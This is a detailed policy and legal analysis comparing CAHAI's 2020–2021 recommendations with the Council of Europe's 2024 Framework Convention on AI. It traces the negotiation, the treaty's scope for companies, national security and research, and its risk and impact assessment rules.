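# CAHAI's proposals and the Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention: what was kept, weakened and dropped

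## From CAHAI's two papers to an adopted treaty, 2019 to 2024

The Framework Convention is a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) whose Parties commit to keeping the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe adopted it on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The Council is an organisation of European States founded in 1949 to protect human rights. It is separate from the European Union, although every EU country belongs to both. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights. Countries outside Europe have joined some of its later treaties, on data protection and cybercrime. Governments run the Council through the Committee of Ministers, where each member State's foreign minister has a seat and ambassadors, called the Ministers' Deputies, handle most of its business.

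The Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) worked from 2019 to 2021 and set out what an AI treaty should contain. Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), negotiated the text from 2022 to March 2024. CAHAI had proposed direct rights for individuals, risk classes and the possibility of bans. The treaty is looser on several of these points, partly because of how governments set up the negotiation.

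### Two papers of advice

The Committee of Ministers created CAHAI on 11 September 2019 to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. According to the Council of Europe's *CAHAI* page, the committee's members included representatives of the then 47 member States, six observer States (Canada, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico and the United States), international organisations, companies, researchers and civil society.

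CAHAI had no mandate to draft a treaty, and both of its papers were advisory. The first was the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (17 December 2020), and the final one was the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2 December 2021). The 2021 paper lists provisions that "could be part of" a binding treaty, written in ordinary prose rather than as articles. CAHAI sent it to the Committee of Ministers for further consideration. No government had committed to these proposals, so States were declining a recommendation when they left one out of the treaty.

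A change of personnel explains little of the difference, since five of the nine people on CAI's first bureau, the small group that steers the committee's work, had sat on CAHAI's. At its first meeting, CAI elected Thomas Schneider of Switzerland as Chair and Gregor Strojin of Slovenia as Vice-Chair, according to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022). Strojin had chaired CAHAI, and Schneider had sat on its bureau.

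### Convention or framework convention

In the feasibility study CAHAI weighed several legal forms, among them a protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights, a new treaty and non-binding guidance. A new treaty could be a convention or a framework convention. Both bind the States that ratify them, and the same law of treaties governs both. They differ in what they typically contain:

- A convention regulates its subject concretely, usually by creating rights and obligations. CAHAI's examples were the Council of Europe's treaties on data protection and cybercrime.
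- A framework convention sets broad principles and areas for action. States take on a general duty to pursue certain objectives or recognise certain rights, without giving those rights directly to people or companies. A person could not rely on such a right merely because a State had ratified the treaty; the State would first have to legislate, with wide discretion over how. The example here was the Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities.

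CAHAI thought concrete rules would give States and companies legal certainty and protect individuals strongly. But it also thought that detailed obligations for AI might be premature, and that an "overly prescriptive and rigid approach" could lead States to reject the treaty, or to sign it and never apply it. Even if rigid rules won wide approval, they could hold back useful research. One option was a less detailed convention. Another was to agree a framework convention and add protocols on specific subjects later, though each protocol would need its own ratifications and could make the whole system harder to comply with.

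CAHAI also warned that member States do not have to ratify a treaty, even one they voted for or signed. And without support from States beyond the membership, such as the observer States, even a binding treaty could fragment the international regulation of AI. Both warnings favour a less demanding treaty, since the easiest way to bring in a reluctant State is to ask less of it. CAHAI did not draw that conclusion. The study's discussion of forms ended with a recommendation for a mix of binding and non-binding instruments, with "a convention or framework convention" at the centre, and left the choice open.

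A year later CAHAI still chose neither label. It recommended a legally binding "transversal" instrument, meaning one that applies across sectors rather than to a single one such as health care or policing. The treaty was to contain "general principles and specific legal norms" but no detailed technical parameters, and CAHAI leaned towards combining duties on States with direct, concrete rights for individuals. It also wanted a treaty that States outside Europe could easily join, and argued that the Council of Europe's standards were universal enough to make this realistic.

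### What the Committee of Ministers asked for

The instruction to CAI was narrower than CAHAI's advice, and its first version seems to have come before ministers had formally considered that advice. CAI's terms of reference, in the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021), took effect on 1 January 2022, while the Ministers' Deputies had CAHAI's final paper on their agenda for 16 February.

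The terms of reference called for an "appropriate legal framework", "conducive to innovation". This could consist of a binding transversal instrument, "including notably general common principles", and further instruments for specific sectors. In April 2022 CAI unanimously recommended that the main instrument be legally binding and open to interested non-member States. Ministers welcomed this at a session in Turin on 20 May, as the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2022) of a CAI bureau meeting confirms. On 30 June the Committee of Ministers told CAI to proceed "speedily". EU Monitor's copy of the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)414* (2022) reproduces the wording, under which the instrument was now to be "focused on general common principles".

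This wording keeps the general principles in CAHAI's formula but drops the specific legal norms. Within months, the change from "including notably" to "focused on" narrowed it further. CAHAI's own mandate had not mentioned innovation. CAHAI wanted the treaty to encourage responsible innovation, but ministers required the whole instrument to support innovation. A delegation that found a draft article too detailed or too burdensome could now cite the committee's own instructions.

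The orders did not, however, settle whether the treaty would be a "convention" or a "framework convention". The terms of reference do not contain the second phrase, and the decision of 30 June 2022 offered both names. CAI kept the word "framework" in square brackets into 2023, as diplomats do to mark an open point. The Council of Europe (2024) simplifies this history in the explanatory report, the commentary it published with the treaty, where it writes that ministers instructed CAI to elaborate "a Framework Convention".

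The instruction did not by itself remove CAHAI's content either. Schneider circulated a first text, the "zero draft", that summer. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on CAI's September session, he and the secretariat said there that the draft took up most of the ideas in the 2021 elements. The draft included a right to human review of certain decisions, definitions of practices that might be prohibited, and a power to impose a moratorium or ban on others. Any of these provisions missing from the treaty were dropped during the negotiation.

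### Who negotiated

Each member State had one vote in CAI. The terms of reference gave non-voting places to the six States that had observed CAHAI. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay joined later, bringing the total to the eleven observer States counted in the explanatory report. The European Commission negotiated for the EU. Another 68 civil society and industry representatives had observer status.

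The EU was late to start negotiating the treaty. It was then negotiating its own AI Act, a regulation that sorts AI systems by risk, and the Commission found a "very significant overlap" between that proposal and the zero draft. Under EU law, only the Union may conclude an international agreement that could affect its common rules, so in August 2022 the Commission asked for authority to negotiate. It wanted the treaty to be fully consistent with EU law and to include a clause letting EU countries apply EU rules among themselves. The Commission still lacked that authority at the September meeting, where the EU delegation told CAI that neither the Commission nor any EU member State could yet take an official position on the draft, though they could ask questions.

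Other delegations were freer to speak. Some, particularly non-European ones, wanted to agree on the overall direction before going through the draft in detail, and said that a potentially global treaty should reflect more than a European point of view. Some argued that the rules should not burden innovation and that CAI should be cautious about making individual provisions binding. They also suggested that the treaty might concentrate on public authorities, and the dispute over scope later extended to companies and national security.

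The observer States' lack of a vote probably mattered little. CAHAI had already said that a treaty without such States would be worth much less, and a State has leverage when the organisation wants its signature. The United States, Canada and Japan had also sat in CAHAI, but only to discuss advice, whereas CAI was discussing obligations they might have to accept.

### The closed drafting group

At the same September meeting, CAI moved the drafting into a smaller body. According to the secretariat's report, the committee decided to establish a Drafting Group of "potential Parties" to the treaty, which would report to the plenary. States and the EU qualified, but NGOs and companies did not.

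The official report attributes the idea only to "some Delegations". The International Chamber of Commerce, a business organisation that attended CAI's meetings, wrote in *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the United States made the proposal and that Canada and the United Kingdom spoke in support. It also wrote that the motion was not formally approved by consensus, although the minutes presented it as approved. Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence* quotes a similar account from the news outlet Euractiv, which reported that the United States wanted to keep countries' positions from becoming public. Euractiv's anonymous sources said that the United States had also put pressure on the secretariat.

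A participant's account and press reporting provide fairly good evidence that the proposal was American. Only the anonymous sources support the claim of pressure. Whether CAI took a decision in September remains in dispute, because the Council of Europe (2022) list of decisions from that meeting also includes the Drafting Group.

The dispute lost most of its practical importance in January 2023, when CAI considered the matter openly and European governments chose to keep the closed group, which may have begun as an American request. AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials, Homo Digitalis and other observers had written to the Chair asking to join the group or at least observe it. Four member States supported closer observation, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on the January session; ICC names Slovenia and Austria among the sympathetic delegations. By ICC's account, the United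 Kingdom and the EU then suggested keeping the arrangement, and the other countries agreed unanimously. The official report gives no vote count and records only that the committee upheld its decision after a discussion.

Observers kept a role under the Chair's plan, which put a plenary before and after each Drafting Group meeting. Everyone in the plenary could propose text before the group met. Within days of the meeting, they would receive the group's new wording with reasons and could comment again. But observers lost access to the bargaining itself, so they could not see which State had objected to what. Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023) attacked the arrangement as contrary to CAI's terms of reference. Those terms required an "inclusive consultation process", which written comments arguably satisfy, so the charge is stronger as a complaint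 about openness than about legality. The explanatory report describes the 68 representatives as "participating in the negotiations together with States". That description is generous, because the Council of Europe's decisions from June 2023 record that the first reading of Chapters I to VI was completed in the Drafting Group.

### Successive drafts and adoption

CAI had until 15 November 2023 to finish the treaty, but finished four months late, after three readings. Most of the dates below come from Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*, a running record of the negotiations.

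| Date | Text | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| July–August 2022 | Zero draft | The Chair's first text, for discussion in September |
| January 2023 | Revised zero draft | Basis for negotiation; public from February |
| July 2023 | Consolidated working draft | After the first reading, with new proposals by the Chair |
| December 2023 | December 2023 draft | Outcome of the second reading |
| March 2024 | Final draft | Finalised at CAI's tenth meeting |

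The July 2023 text no longer has brackets around "Framework" in its title, so negotiators seem to have settled on a framework convention during the first reading, a year after ministers had left the treaty's form open.

The Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, gave its opinion on 16 April 2024. It welcomed the draft but proposed amendments. One of its objections was that the text did not cover public and private actors equally. The Ministers' Deputies approved the draft on 30 April, and the Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May.

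### Signature and ratification

The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) lists eleven signatories that day: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Montenegro, Norway, the Republic of Moldova, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. Of the eleven observer States, only Israel and the United States signed that day. The other States that took part in the drafting may sign at any time, but a State that did not take part needs an invitation from the Committee of Ministers, which can issue one only once the treaty is in force.

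The treaty was not yet in force in June 2025. The EU had signed but not ratified it. On 3 June the Commission proposed ratification, which requires the European Parliament's consent and a qualified majority of EU governments. The Commission intends to implement the treaty within the EU through the AI Act and other existing EU law, and it attached a draft declaration applying the treaty's principles and obligations to companies. The United States had also signed, but signing does not oblige it to ratify. More signatures and ratifications may have followed by December 2026.

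## Which activities the treaty covers: companies, national security and research

Article 3 sets the treaty's scope, which determines where its other articles apply. A duty to assess the risks of AI systems does little for a job applicant if the treaty does not cover the employer's software. CAHAI wanted the treaty to cover companies and governments alike, and left national security for later discussion. The adopted article treats most companies differently from public authorities, lets each Party exclude national security, and exempts much research.

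### From one rule to three options

In its 2021 elements for the treaty, CAHAI proposed covering the development, design and use of AI by both public and private actors. It repeated this in its proposals on the treaty's purpose, scope and fundamental principles. Public bodies would have had additional duties, such as reviewing certain automated decisions, but the basic principles would have applied to a bank's credit-scoring system as much as to a tax office's AI system.

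The Chair's first text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), followed this advice by having Parties apply the treaty "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a legal analysis of the treaty and its drafts, describes this as direct regulation of private actors. That description needs some care, because the draft addressed its duties to States, which would have applied them to companies through national law. Governments later disputed whether each State had to hold companies to the treaty's rules at all.

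The Chair's January 2023 text, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), kept the phrase about public and private actors but began to separate their duties, even before the first reading. One chapter covered public authorities, and another covered goods and services in essential areas such as health, housing, employment and finance. In those areas, a Party had to ensure that AI complied with domestic and international law insofar as that law already required companies to respect human rights.

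The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (July 2023) no longer mentioned public or private actors in its scope article. Stoyanova reads this as the point at which the drafts stopped regulating companies directly. The article could also be read as covering everyone, since it applied to all AI systems with the potential to interfere with human rights and named no actor. The Chair had marked the article as a proposal that CAI had yet to discuss.

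By December 2023 governments had three options, which the Council of Europe (2023) published in that month's draft:

- Option A kept the July wording and drew no distinction between actors.
- Option B applied the treaty to public authorities and bodies acting for them. For other private bodies, each Party would take "appropriate steps for the realisation of this Convention".
- Option C used the broad wording of Option A but put a distinction in a later chapter. Parties would take all appropriate measures, including legislation, for public authorities, and would "address progressively risks and impacts" from private bodies.

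Negotiators presumably understood the neutral July wording to include companies, since Option A was the alternative to a public–private split. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* describes the dispute over companies as unresolved even as other parts of the text grew weaker.

The final article combines the division in Option B with the phrase about risks and impacts in Option C. Negotiators dropped "progressively", so a Party cannot treat the duty as a distant goal. They also dropped Option C's requirement to deal with companies "in accordance with the requirements of this Convention". A Party's actions need only conform with the treaty's object and purpose.

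### What Article 3(1) requires

Article 3(1)(a) of the adopted text (Council of Europe, 2024, Treaty Series No. 225) requires parties to apply the treaty to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors acting on their behalf. The Council of Europe's explanatory report defines a public authority broadly, from supranational bodies down to municipalities, and includes private persons who exercise official powers. Article 3(1)(a) also covers a company that provides a service under a government contract.

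Stoyanova points out that the rule follows general international law, under which a State is responsible for its own organs, for bodies to which it delegates public powers, and for those it directs or controls. Lawyers disagree about what counts as a public power, so some contractors will be hard to classify.

Article 3(1)(b) covers all other private actors. Each Party must "address risks and impacts" from their AI activities, and must declare when it signs or ratifies how it intends to do this. It can apply Chapters II to VI to these actors, or it can take "other appropriate measures", which the treaty does not define. Chapters II to VI contain most of the treaty's substance, including its principles, remedies and rules on risk assessment. A Party may amend its declaration at any time, and the article does not prevent it from switching from the first option to the second.

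The second choice still carries a binding duty. According to the explanatory report, a Party must adopt or maintain measures, and merely acknowledging a risk is not enough. But the measures can be administrative or voluntary. A government could therefore rely on an industry code that companies are free to ignore, although it would have to argue that the code addressed the risks. The drafters expected Parties that take this route to develop their approach over time, but the treaty sets no deadline.

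Stoyanova finds the legal difference between the two choices hard to identify, because both leave States wide discretion. Even Chapters II to VI mostly require Parties to "adopt or maintain" measures, and the explanatory report allows administrative measures there too. But those chapters also require particular results. For example, a Party that applies them to companies must ensure that people whose rights an AI system violates can complain to a competent authority, while a Party that chooses other measures can decide whether to provide for complaints.

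Stoyanova also argues that Article 3(1)(b) creates positive obligations like those under the European Convention on Human Rights, which can require a State to protect people from harm by private actors. On this reading, a Party that kept relying on a voluntary code after the code had plainly failed would probably be in breach.

### Who wanted the narrower scope

Evidence about individual States' positions is uneven because governments negotiated in confidence. Stoyanova asked CAI's secretariat about the preparatory documents, which include those positions, and learned in April 2025 that they were not public. This is normal for the Council of Europe, whose Committee of Ministers in the 1960s rejected a proposal to publish such papers. The available evidence is mainly written comments on the zero draft, which Statewatch published, and press reports.

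In the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Japan called the scope article "unclear and too broad". Switzerland wanted the treaty to reflect the different responsibilities of public and private actors and, where appropriate, to set specific requirements for governments. Neither country asked CAI to exclude companies. The European Commission against Racism and Intolerance, a Council of Europe body, regretted that the draft's stricter rules applied only to public bodies, arguing that discrimination by private ones was no less frequent or damaging.

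The British comments are limited evidence that the United Kingdom sided with the United States on covering companies. Statewatch suggested this alignment because the United Kingdom, unlike several other delegations, did not say that the treaty should cover the private sector. But Statewatch wrongly wrote that the zero draft covered only the public sector. The draft already covered companies, so a government content with that had no need to ask for it. The comments were also officials' initial views, written between two administrations.

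Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023) reported that the United States had pushed from the first day, with support from the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel, to limit the treaty to public bodies. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* adds Japan to these supporters. Babická and Giacomin, in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, cite media reports that name a similar group without Canada. Both work for the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation that commented on the zero draft. The United States probably led the effort, though these accounts may all rest on the same few sources.

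The motives are harder to establish. The Global Governance Institute refers to American concerns about binding obligations. In the Council of Europe's compilation, Sweden asked about the administrative burden of the draft's risk assessments and noted that such burdens often cause concern where innovation is at stake. It did not link this to the coverage of companies. Statewatch found a similar worry about burdens on companies in the British comments. Other motives can only be inferred. For example, a government with no general AI law may not want a treaty to commit it to passing one.

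The EU had reason to want the treaty to cover companies broadly. The AI Act already regulates private providers and users of AI, so a broad treaty would have added few obligations for firms in Europe and might have subjected their foreign competitors to similar rules. This too is an inference, but the EU's later draft declaration is consistent with it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, was part of the Commission's delegation. Any objections it raised in the drafting group remain confidential.

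The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) had asked for a treaty "addressed to all stakeholders", and in April 2024 it objected to the unequal treatment of public and private actors. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which had submitted comments on the zero draft, warned in *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* that this unequal treatment could create a significant loophole.

### The case for the compromise, and against it

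CAHAI recommended a treaty that States outside Europe could join, and this is the best argument for compromise. By the time Stoyanova wrote in 2025, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay had signed. The United Kingdom has also signed, so all five States that the press reports name as wanting a narrower scope are signatories. But they might have signed a broader treaty too, and signing does not commit them to ratifying. The Global Governance Institute found it difficult to see the US Senate ratifying any major new human rights treaty. If that is right, European governments weakened the text partly for a State that may never be bound by it.

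A second argument for flexibility, made in the explanatory report, is that the Parties' laws, traditions and practices differ. One country may pass an AI statute while another relies on its existing discrimination and data protection law. But Article 1(2) already allows for these differences by letting each Party use existing law, including law that does not mention AI, and adapt its measures to the severity and probability of harm. Legal diversity therefore does not explain why companies needed a separate rule as well, and political disagreement is a better explanation.

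Babická and Giacomin object that neither the treaty nor its commentary explains what "other appropriate measures" are, which makes the law less predictable in the private sector, where much of the technology is developed and deployed. CAHAI wanted a wide membership partly to create a "level playing field" for industry across borders. The compromise undercuts that aim, because the same company could have to meet the treaty's principles in one Party and face only a voluntary code in another.

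### Declarations so far

Norway has declared that it will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors. According to Babická and Giacomin, it was the only one of the first ten signatories to have made a declaration by late 2024. A State can wait until it ratifies to make its declaration, so the others have not necessarily chosen weaker measures.

The EU plans to make the same choice as Norway. The draft declaration in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available or use them there. Under the proposed decision, in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025), the EU would implement the treaty "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law. The treaty would therefore add few or no duties for companies in the EU beyond those in the AI Act.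 Declarations by the United States, Canada and Japan will be more informative, if those countries ratify.

### National security and defence

CAHAI excluded national defence because the Council of Europe's founding Statute places it outside the organisation's scope. It did not decide whether the treaty could cover national security or "dual use" systems, which have civilian uses as well as military or security ones, and its 2021 elements recommended further consideration of both because of "possible difficulties". Its feasibility study a year earlier had treated security as a ground for limited and proportionate exceptions.

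The early drafts were close to the feasibility study on this point. The zero draft excluded defence but not national security. It let governments restrict certain individual rights, such as human review of decisions, on grounds that included national security, but only if the restriction was necessary and proportionate. The treaty would therefore have covered intelligence services, and their governments would have had to justify each restriction. The July 2023 draft still treated security as a possible ground for exceptions to the treaty's principles, but allowed only exceptions that a Party's domestic law and international obligations already permitted.

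In December 2023 governments were choosing between several options for how the treaty would treat national security. One would have let a Party restrict the treaty's provisions where AI activities were "necessary to protect essential national security interests". Another would have preserved a Party's freedom to take measures "it determines are necessary", consistent with international law. The option closest to the final text would have removed the duty to apply the treaty to activities protecting "essential" security interests, but only "if" those activities complied with international law and respected democratic institutions.

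Article 3(2) is looser than that formula. It exempts a Party from applying the treaty to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", dropping the word "essential" and replacing "if" with "with the understanding that". A Party whose activities violated human rights law would have lost the exemption under the December wording, but it can now argue that the exemption still holds and that any violation is a matter for other treaties. In April 2024, PACE had proposed limiting the exemption to activities in line with international human rights law, which would have made compliance a condition again.

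Babická and Giacomin report that the European Commission lobbied for an explicit exclusion of systems developed exclusively for national security and defence, to match the AI Act. If so, the EU's position on security was much less protective than its position on companies, and it shares responsibility for the narrower treaty with States outside the Union.

The reference to human rights law restores some of the protection that the exemption removes. According to the explanatory report, security activities that interfere with human rights must have a basis in law, respect the essence of those rights and, where the State's existing obligations require it, be necessary and proportionate. The European Convention on Human Rights already imposes such tests on members of the Council of Europe. Babická and Giacomin contrast the European Court of Human Rights' case-by-case approach with the treaty's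 "blanket exemption", but acknowledge that the Court has not always been consistent in how much latitude it gives States.

The clause therefore preserves obligations that States already had, but it does not restore the treaty's own duties to document AI systems, assess their risks and give people enough information to contest a decision. Someone who suspects that an intelligence service's software has misidentified them can still bring a human rights claim where the law allows one, but the treaty will not help them obtain the records they need to prove it. Protection also varies between Parties because some, such as the United States, are not bound by the European Convention.

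The explanatory report sets out some limits to the national security exemption. The treaty still covers ordinary law enforcement, even against threats to public security, as long as national security interests are not at stake. It also covers dual-use systems insofar as they are intended for purposes other than national security. Neither the report nor Article 3 specifies who decides when national security is at stake. In practice, the government will usually make that judgement first.

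Article 3(4) excludes national defence entirely, as CAHAI had advised. Babická and Giacomin consider even this exclusion too broad, because the Statute also makes the Council of Europe responsible for human rights, which States must respect in military matters too. They add that military technology is often put to civilian use later. Japan had raised a related problem in 2022, doubting that anyone could sharply separate a system's intended uses while it was still being designed.

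### Research and development

CAHAI wanted researchers to work freely, within certain limits and in full compliance with the Council of Europe's human rights standards. Its proposed scope included the design and development of AI, and it was willing to consider bans on some research. The zero draft accordingly would have required Parties to keep AI research compatible with "core values of democratic societies".

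The July 2023 draft introduced an exemption for research and development, unless someone tested or used a system in ways that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. In December one proposal would instead have stated explicitly that the treaty covered research. The adopted Article 3(3) keeps the exemption but limits it to systems "not yet made available for use". The exemption does not affect Article 13, which calls on Parties to enable supervised environments for testing AI, or Article 25(2), which requires them to share relevant information about risks, including those that arise in research.

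Babická and Giacomin object that without an early check, developers may create systems that violate human rights by default. They also find it unclear how anyone would identify potentially harmful testing in advance. Under the explanatory report, once a developer makes a system available, the system should in principle comply with the treaty, including in its design and development. This partly answers the first objection, because a regulator could then examine how the developer had built the system. But that check comes late and depends on the report, which is not authoritative. Neither the treaty nor the report specifies whether a company that uses a system only internally has made it "available for use".

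### One product, three users

Suppose that a company sells the same face-recognition product to a shop, a police force and an intelligence service in one country. The software and its error rate are identical, but the treaty treats the three customers differently:

| User and purpose | Provision | What the treaty requires |
|---|---|---|
| A shop looks for known shoplifters | Article 3(1)(b) | The State must address the risks, either by applying Chapters II to VI or by other measures, possibly voluntary ones |
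| A police force looks for a robbery suspect | Article 3(1)(a) | The State must apply the treaty |
| An intelligence service looks for a suspected foreign agent | Article 3(2) | The State need not apply the treaty, but its other human rights obligations remain |

A small change in the facts can move a user from one row to another. If the police hire the shop's security contractor to search for suspects, the contractor is acting for a public authority and the State must apply the treaty to that work. If the shop passes on its matches without being asked, it probably remains an ordinary private actor, though a court might disagree if the practice became routine and the police began directing it. If the police search for someone who threatens national security, the government can invoke Article 3(2) to exempt that search, but the treaty still covers the force's ordinary investigations.

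The national security exemption also covers companies that work for an intelligence service, because the explanatory report applies it regardless of who carries out the activity. A manufacturer with such a contract is not exempt when it sells to shops. The treaty does exempt the manufacturer's laboratory work before the first sale, unless it tests the product in a way that could interfere with human rights, for instance by scanning shoppers who do not know they are part of a trial.

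## Risk classification, impact assessment and bans

For the activities that the treaty covers, Article 16 requires Parties to identify and manage the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. CAHAI had the same aim but proposed a common procedure that would classify every system by risk and could end in a ban. The treaty keeps most of what that procedure would have examined, but leaves risk classification and decisions on bans to each Party.

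### CAHAI's procedure

CAHAI took a risk-based approach, in which the law demands more of people who build or use riskier systems. It thought that risk depended on more than the technology. The Council of Europe's feasibility study describes AI systems as "socio-technical", meaning their effects depend on their data, purpose, scale and surroundings as well as their design. The same software could therefore be harmless in one office and risky in another. A system with an error rate close to zero can still harm thousands of people if an authority applies it to millions.

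The Council of Europe's 2021 elements turned this idea into a procedure:

1. Every AI system undergoes an initial review. CAHAI did not specify who would carry it out.
2. The system receives a risk class on the basis of that review. CAHAI's examples were low, high and unacceptable risk.
3. If there are "clear and objective indications" of relevant risks, the system undergoes a full human rights, democracy and rule of law impact assessment, or HUDERIA.
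4. The result may confirm or change the risk class. Measures to reduce the risk follow and, if these are not enough, prohibition.
5. The assessment starts again when the system changes substantially. CAHAI also suggested a new assessment when someone uses the system in a new context or for a new purpose.

HUDERIA had four steps, in which assessors would identify the risks, judge how likely and severe the effects were, examine who was responsible for reducing them, and finally choose safeguards and keep evaluating their results. For the second step, CAHAI listed more than a dozen factors, including the system's autonomy, the quality of its data, unintended uses, the involvement of vulnerable people and whether the harm was reversible.

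CAHAI expected effects on democracy and the rule of law to be harder to assess than effects on human rights, where States' obligations are clearer. It suggested using effects on human rights as evidence of effects on the other two. For example, a system that hampers free elections also hampers democracy, and one that interferes with fair trials damages the rule of law. The more severe or widespread the effects, the more widely assessors would have to consult, particularly with outsiders the system might harm.

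CAHAI reserved the full assessment for systems whose initial review showed signs of risk, because a full assessment takes time and money. It also warned that assessments would be unjustifiably costly if they differed from what domestic regulators already required.

CAHAI intended only part of this scheme to be binding. It wanted the treaty to provide for a method of risk classification, and thought some of the criteria might need to be in the treaty too. But it proposed HUDERIA as a non-binding model to supplement the treaty, so leaving HUDERIA out of the adopted text was consistent with CAHAI's proposal.

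### What Article 16 keeps

The treaty adopted by the Council of Europe (2024) states the risk-based approach in Article 1(2), under which a Party's measures must vary as necessary with the severity and probability of harm. Article 16(1) requires each Party to "adopt or maintain" measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks. Much of CAHAI's assessment reappears in Article 16(2), which requires these measures to:

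- take account of a system's context and intended use, and of how severe and probable its effects are;
- consider, where appropriate, the views of people whose rights it may affect;
- apply repeatedly throughout the system's lifecycle;
- include monitoring and documentation;
- require testing, where appropriate, before first use and after significant modification.

Under Article 16(3), Parties must also have measures that seek to ensure an adequate response to any harm.

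The article sets no common risk classes and does not require an initial review of every system. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, a Party may create risk classes in its regulations, leave assessment to those who develop and use the systems, or combine the two. It may also limit their assessments to categories of system it has defined in advance. A system outside those categories might then never be reviewed individually, even if someone put it to an unusual and harmful use that CAHAI's initial review might have caught.

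The looser rule is defensible, since few people would want a formal review of every spam filter. A government also has to consider which uses are risky before it can define categories, and according to the explanatory report, each Party is expected to start with such an assessment. But an assessment of kinds of use can miss an individual system that is not typical of its kind.

Without common classes, one Party can class a product as high-risk while another classes it as low-risk. The explanatory report nevertheless describes Article 16 as intended to provide "a uniform approach" to assessing risk, but adds that Parties are best placed to make their own regulatory choices. The wording "a uniform approach" may come from the HUDERIA methodology. A confidential Council of Europe draft of the methodology, which Statewatch published, used nearly the same words. In that draft, a shared set of criteria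 was meant to make assessments uniform, whereas Article 16 has only a general list of factors.

Governments also loosened the article late in the negotiation. The whole article was still in square brackets in the December 2023 draft (Council of Europe, 2023). That draft would have made Parties require "sufficient" preventive and mitigating measures and, where appropriate, publication of information about efforts to manage risk. The final article does not mention publication. The draft also listed the duration and reversibility of harm as factors, which now appear only in the explanatory report. However, the final article adds a duty to test systems again after a significant modification.

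### Counting benefits

CAHAI wrote that HUDERIA was "not designed to balance negative and positive impacts". Assessors would establish the harm before anyone considered whether a legitimate interest could justify using the system despite its interference with rights. That interference would have to be prescribed by law, proportionate and necessary in a democratic society.

The explanatory report lets assessments take account, where appropriate, of "projected benefits for society as a whole" and positive effects on human rights. Microsoft had similarly proposed, in the Council of Europe's 2022 compilation of comments, that developers' assessments record a system's intended benefits.

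The order matters because benefits are easy to project and may go to people other than those harmed. If a welfare office expects its fraud-detection system to save money, an assessor who weighs the savings at the start may rate the system as acceptable and never reach the stricter test of necessity. However, the permission to weigh benefits at the start comes from a non-authoritative commentary, and Article 16 itself mentions only risks and adverse impacts. Article 4 still requires Parties to keep AI activities consistent with their human rights obligations, including the test of necessity where it applies.

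### HUDERIA from proposal to guidance

The Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI, had prepared an assurance framework for CAHAI with four parts: a preliminary risk analysis, a process for involving affected people, an impact assessment, and an "assurance case", a documented argument that a system meets its human rights goals. When CAI took over, its secretariat continued the work. The Council of Europe's *Outline of HUDERIA Risk and Impact Assessment Methodology* (2022) cites CAHAI's paragraphs on impact assessment.

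The Institute's David Leslie, a consultant to the secretariat, helped present the methodology to CAI that September. According to the Council of Europe's *2nd Plenary Meeting* (2023), its five parts were risk analysis, stakeholder engagement, impact assessment, mitigation and repetition. The risk analysis would consider how close a system was to the actual decision, which rights it could affect, whether it operated in a sensitive sector, and any other risk factors. Delegations asked who would use the methodology, how authorities would supervise compliance, and whether it was compatible with other international standards.

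The Chair's zero draft of the Council of Europe convention would have made HUDERIA more binding than CAHAI had asked. It would have required Parties to adopt a risk methodology based on a model in the treaty's appendix, but the appendix contained only the words "Under development".

The Chair changed course in November, after CAI's bureau had examined a draft of the methodology. The Council of Europe's *Proposal regarding the examination of issues relating to risk and impact assessment* (2022) recommended three levels:

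- a general duty in the treaty to conduct an assessment with certain defined elements;
- a separate, non-binding methodology to guide the Parties;
- a non-binding practical model for applying the methodology.

The Chair cited the complexity and importance of both texts. The plan would give CAI until the end of 2024 to finish HUDERIA, about a year after its deadline for the treaty. ICC reports that in January 2023 several delegations mentioned an event that had shown how many risk assessment instruments already existed, and argued for care over how the different frameworks would interact.

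The Chair also offered two ways to adopt the methodology. A recommendation by the Committee of Ministers would have had political weight, but only for member States, and the Committee would have had to approve every revision. Adoption by CAI would have carried less authority but made revision easier. CAI adopted the Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) on 28 November 2024.

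HUDERIA now consists of this methodology and a model called COBRA, short for Context-Based Risk Analysis. According to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* page, COBRA helps users collect information about a system's context, design and deployment, identify potential risks and decide on safeguards. Public bodies and companies can use it, and Parties may adapt it in whole or in part.

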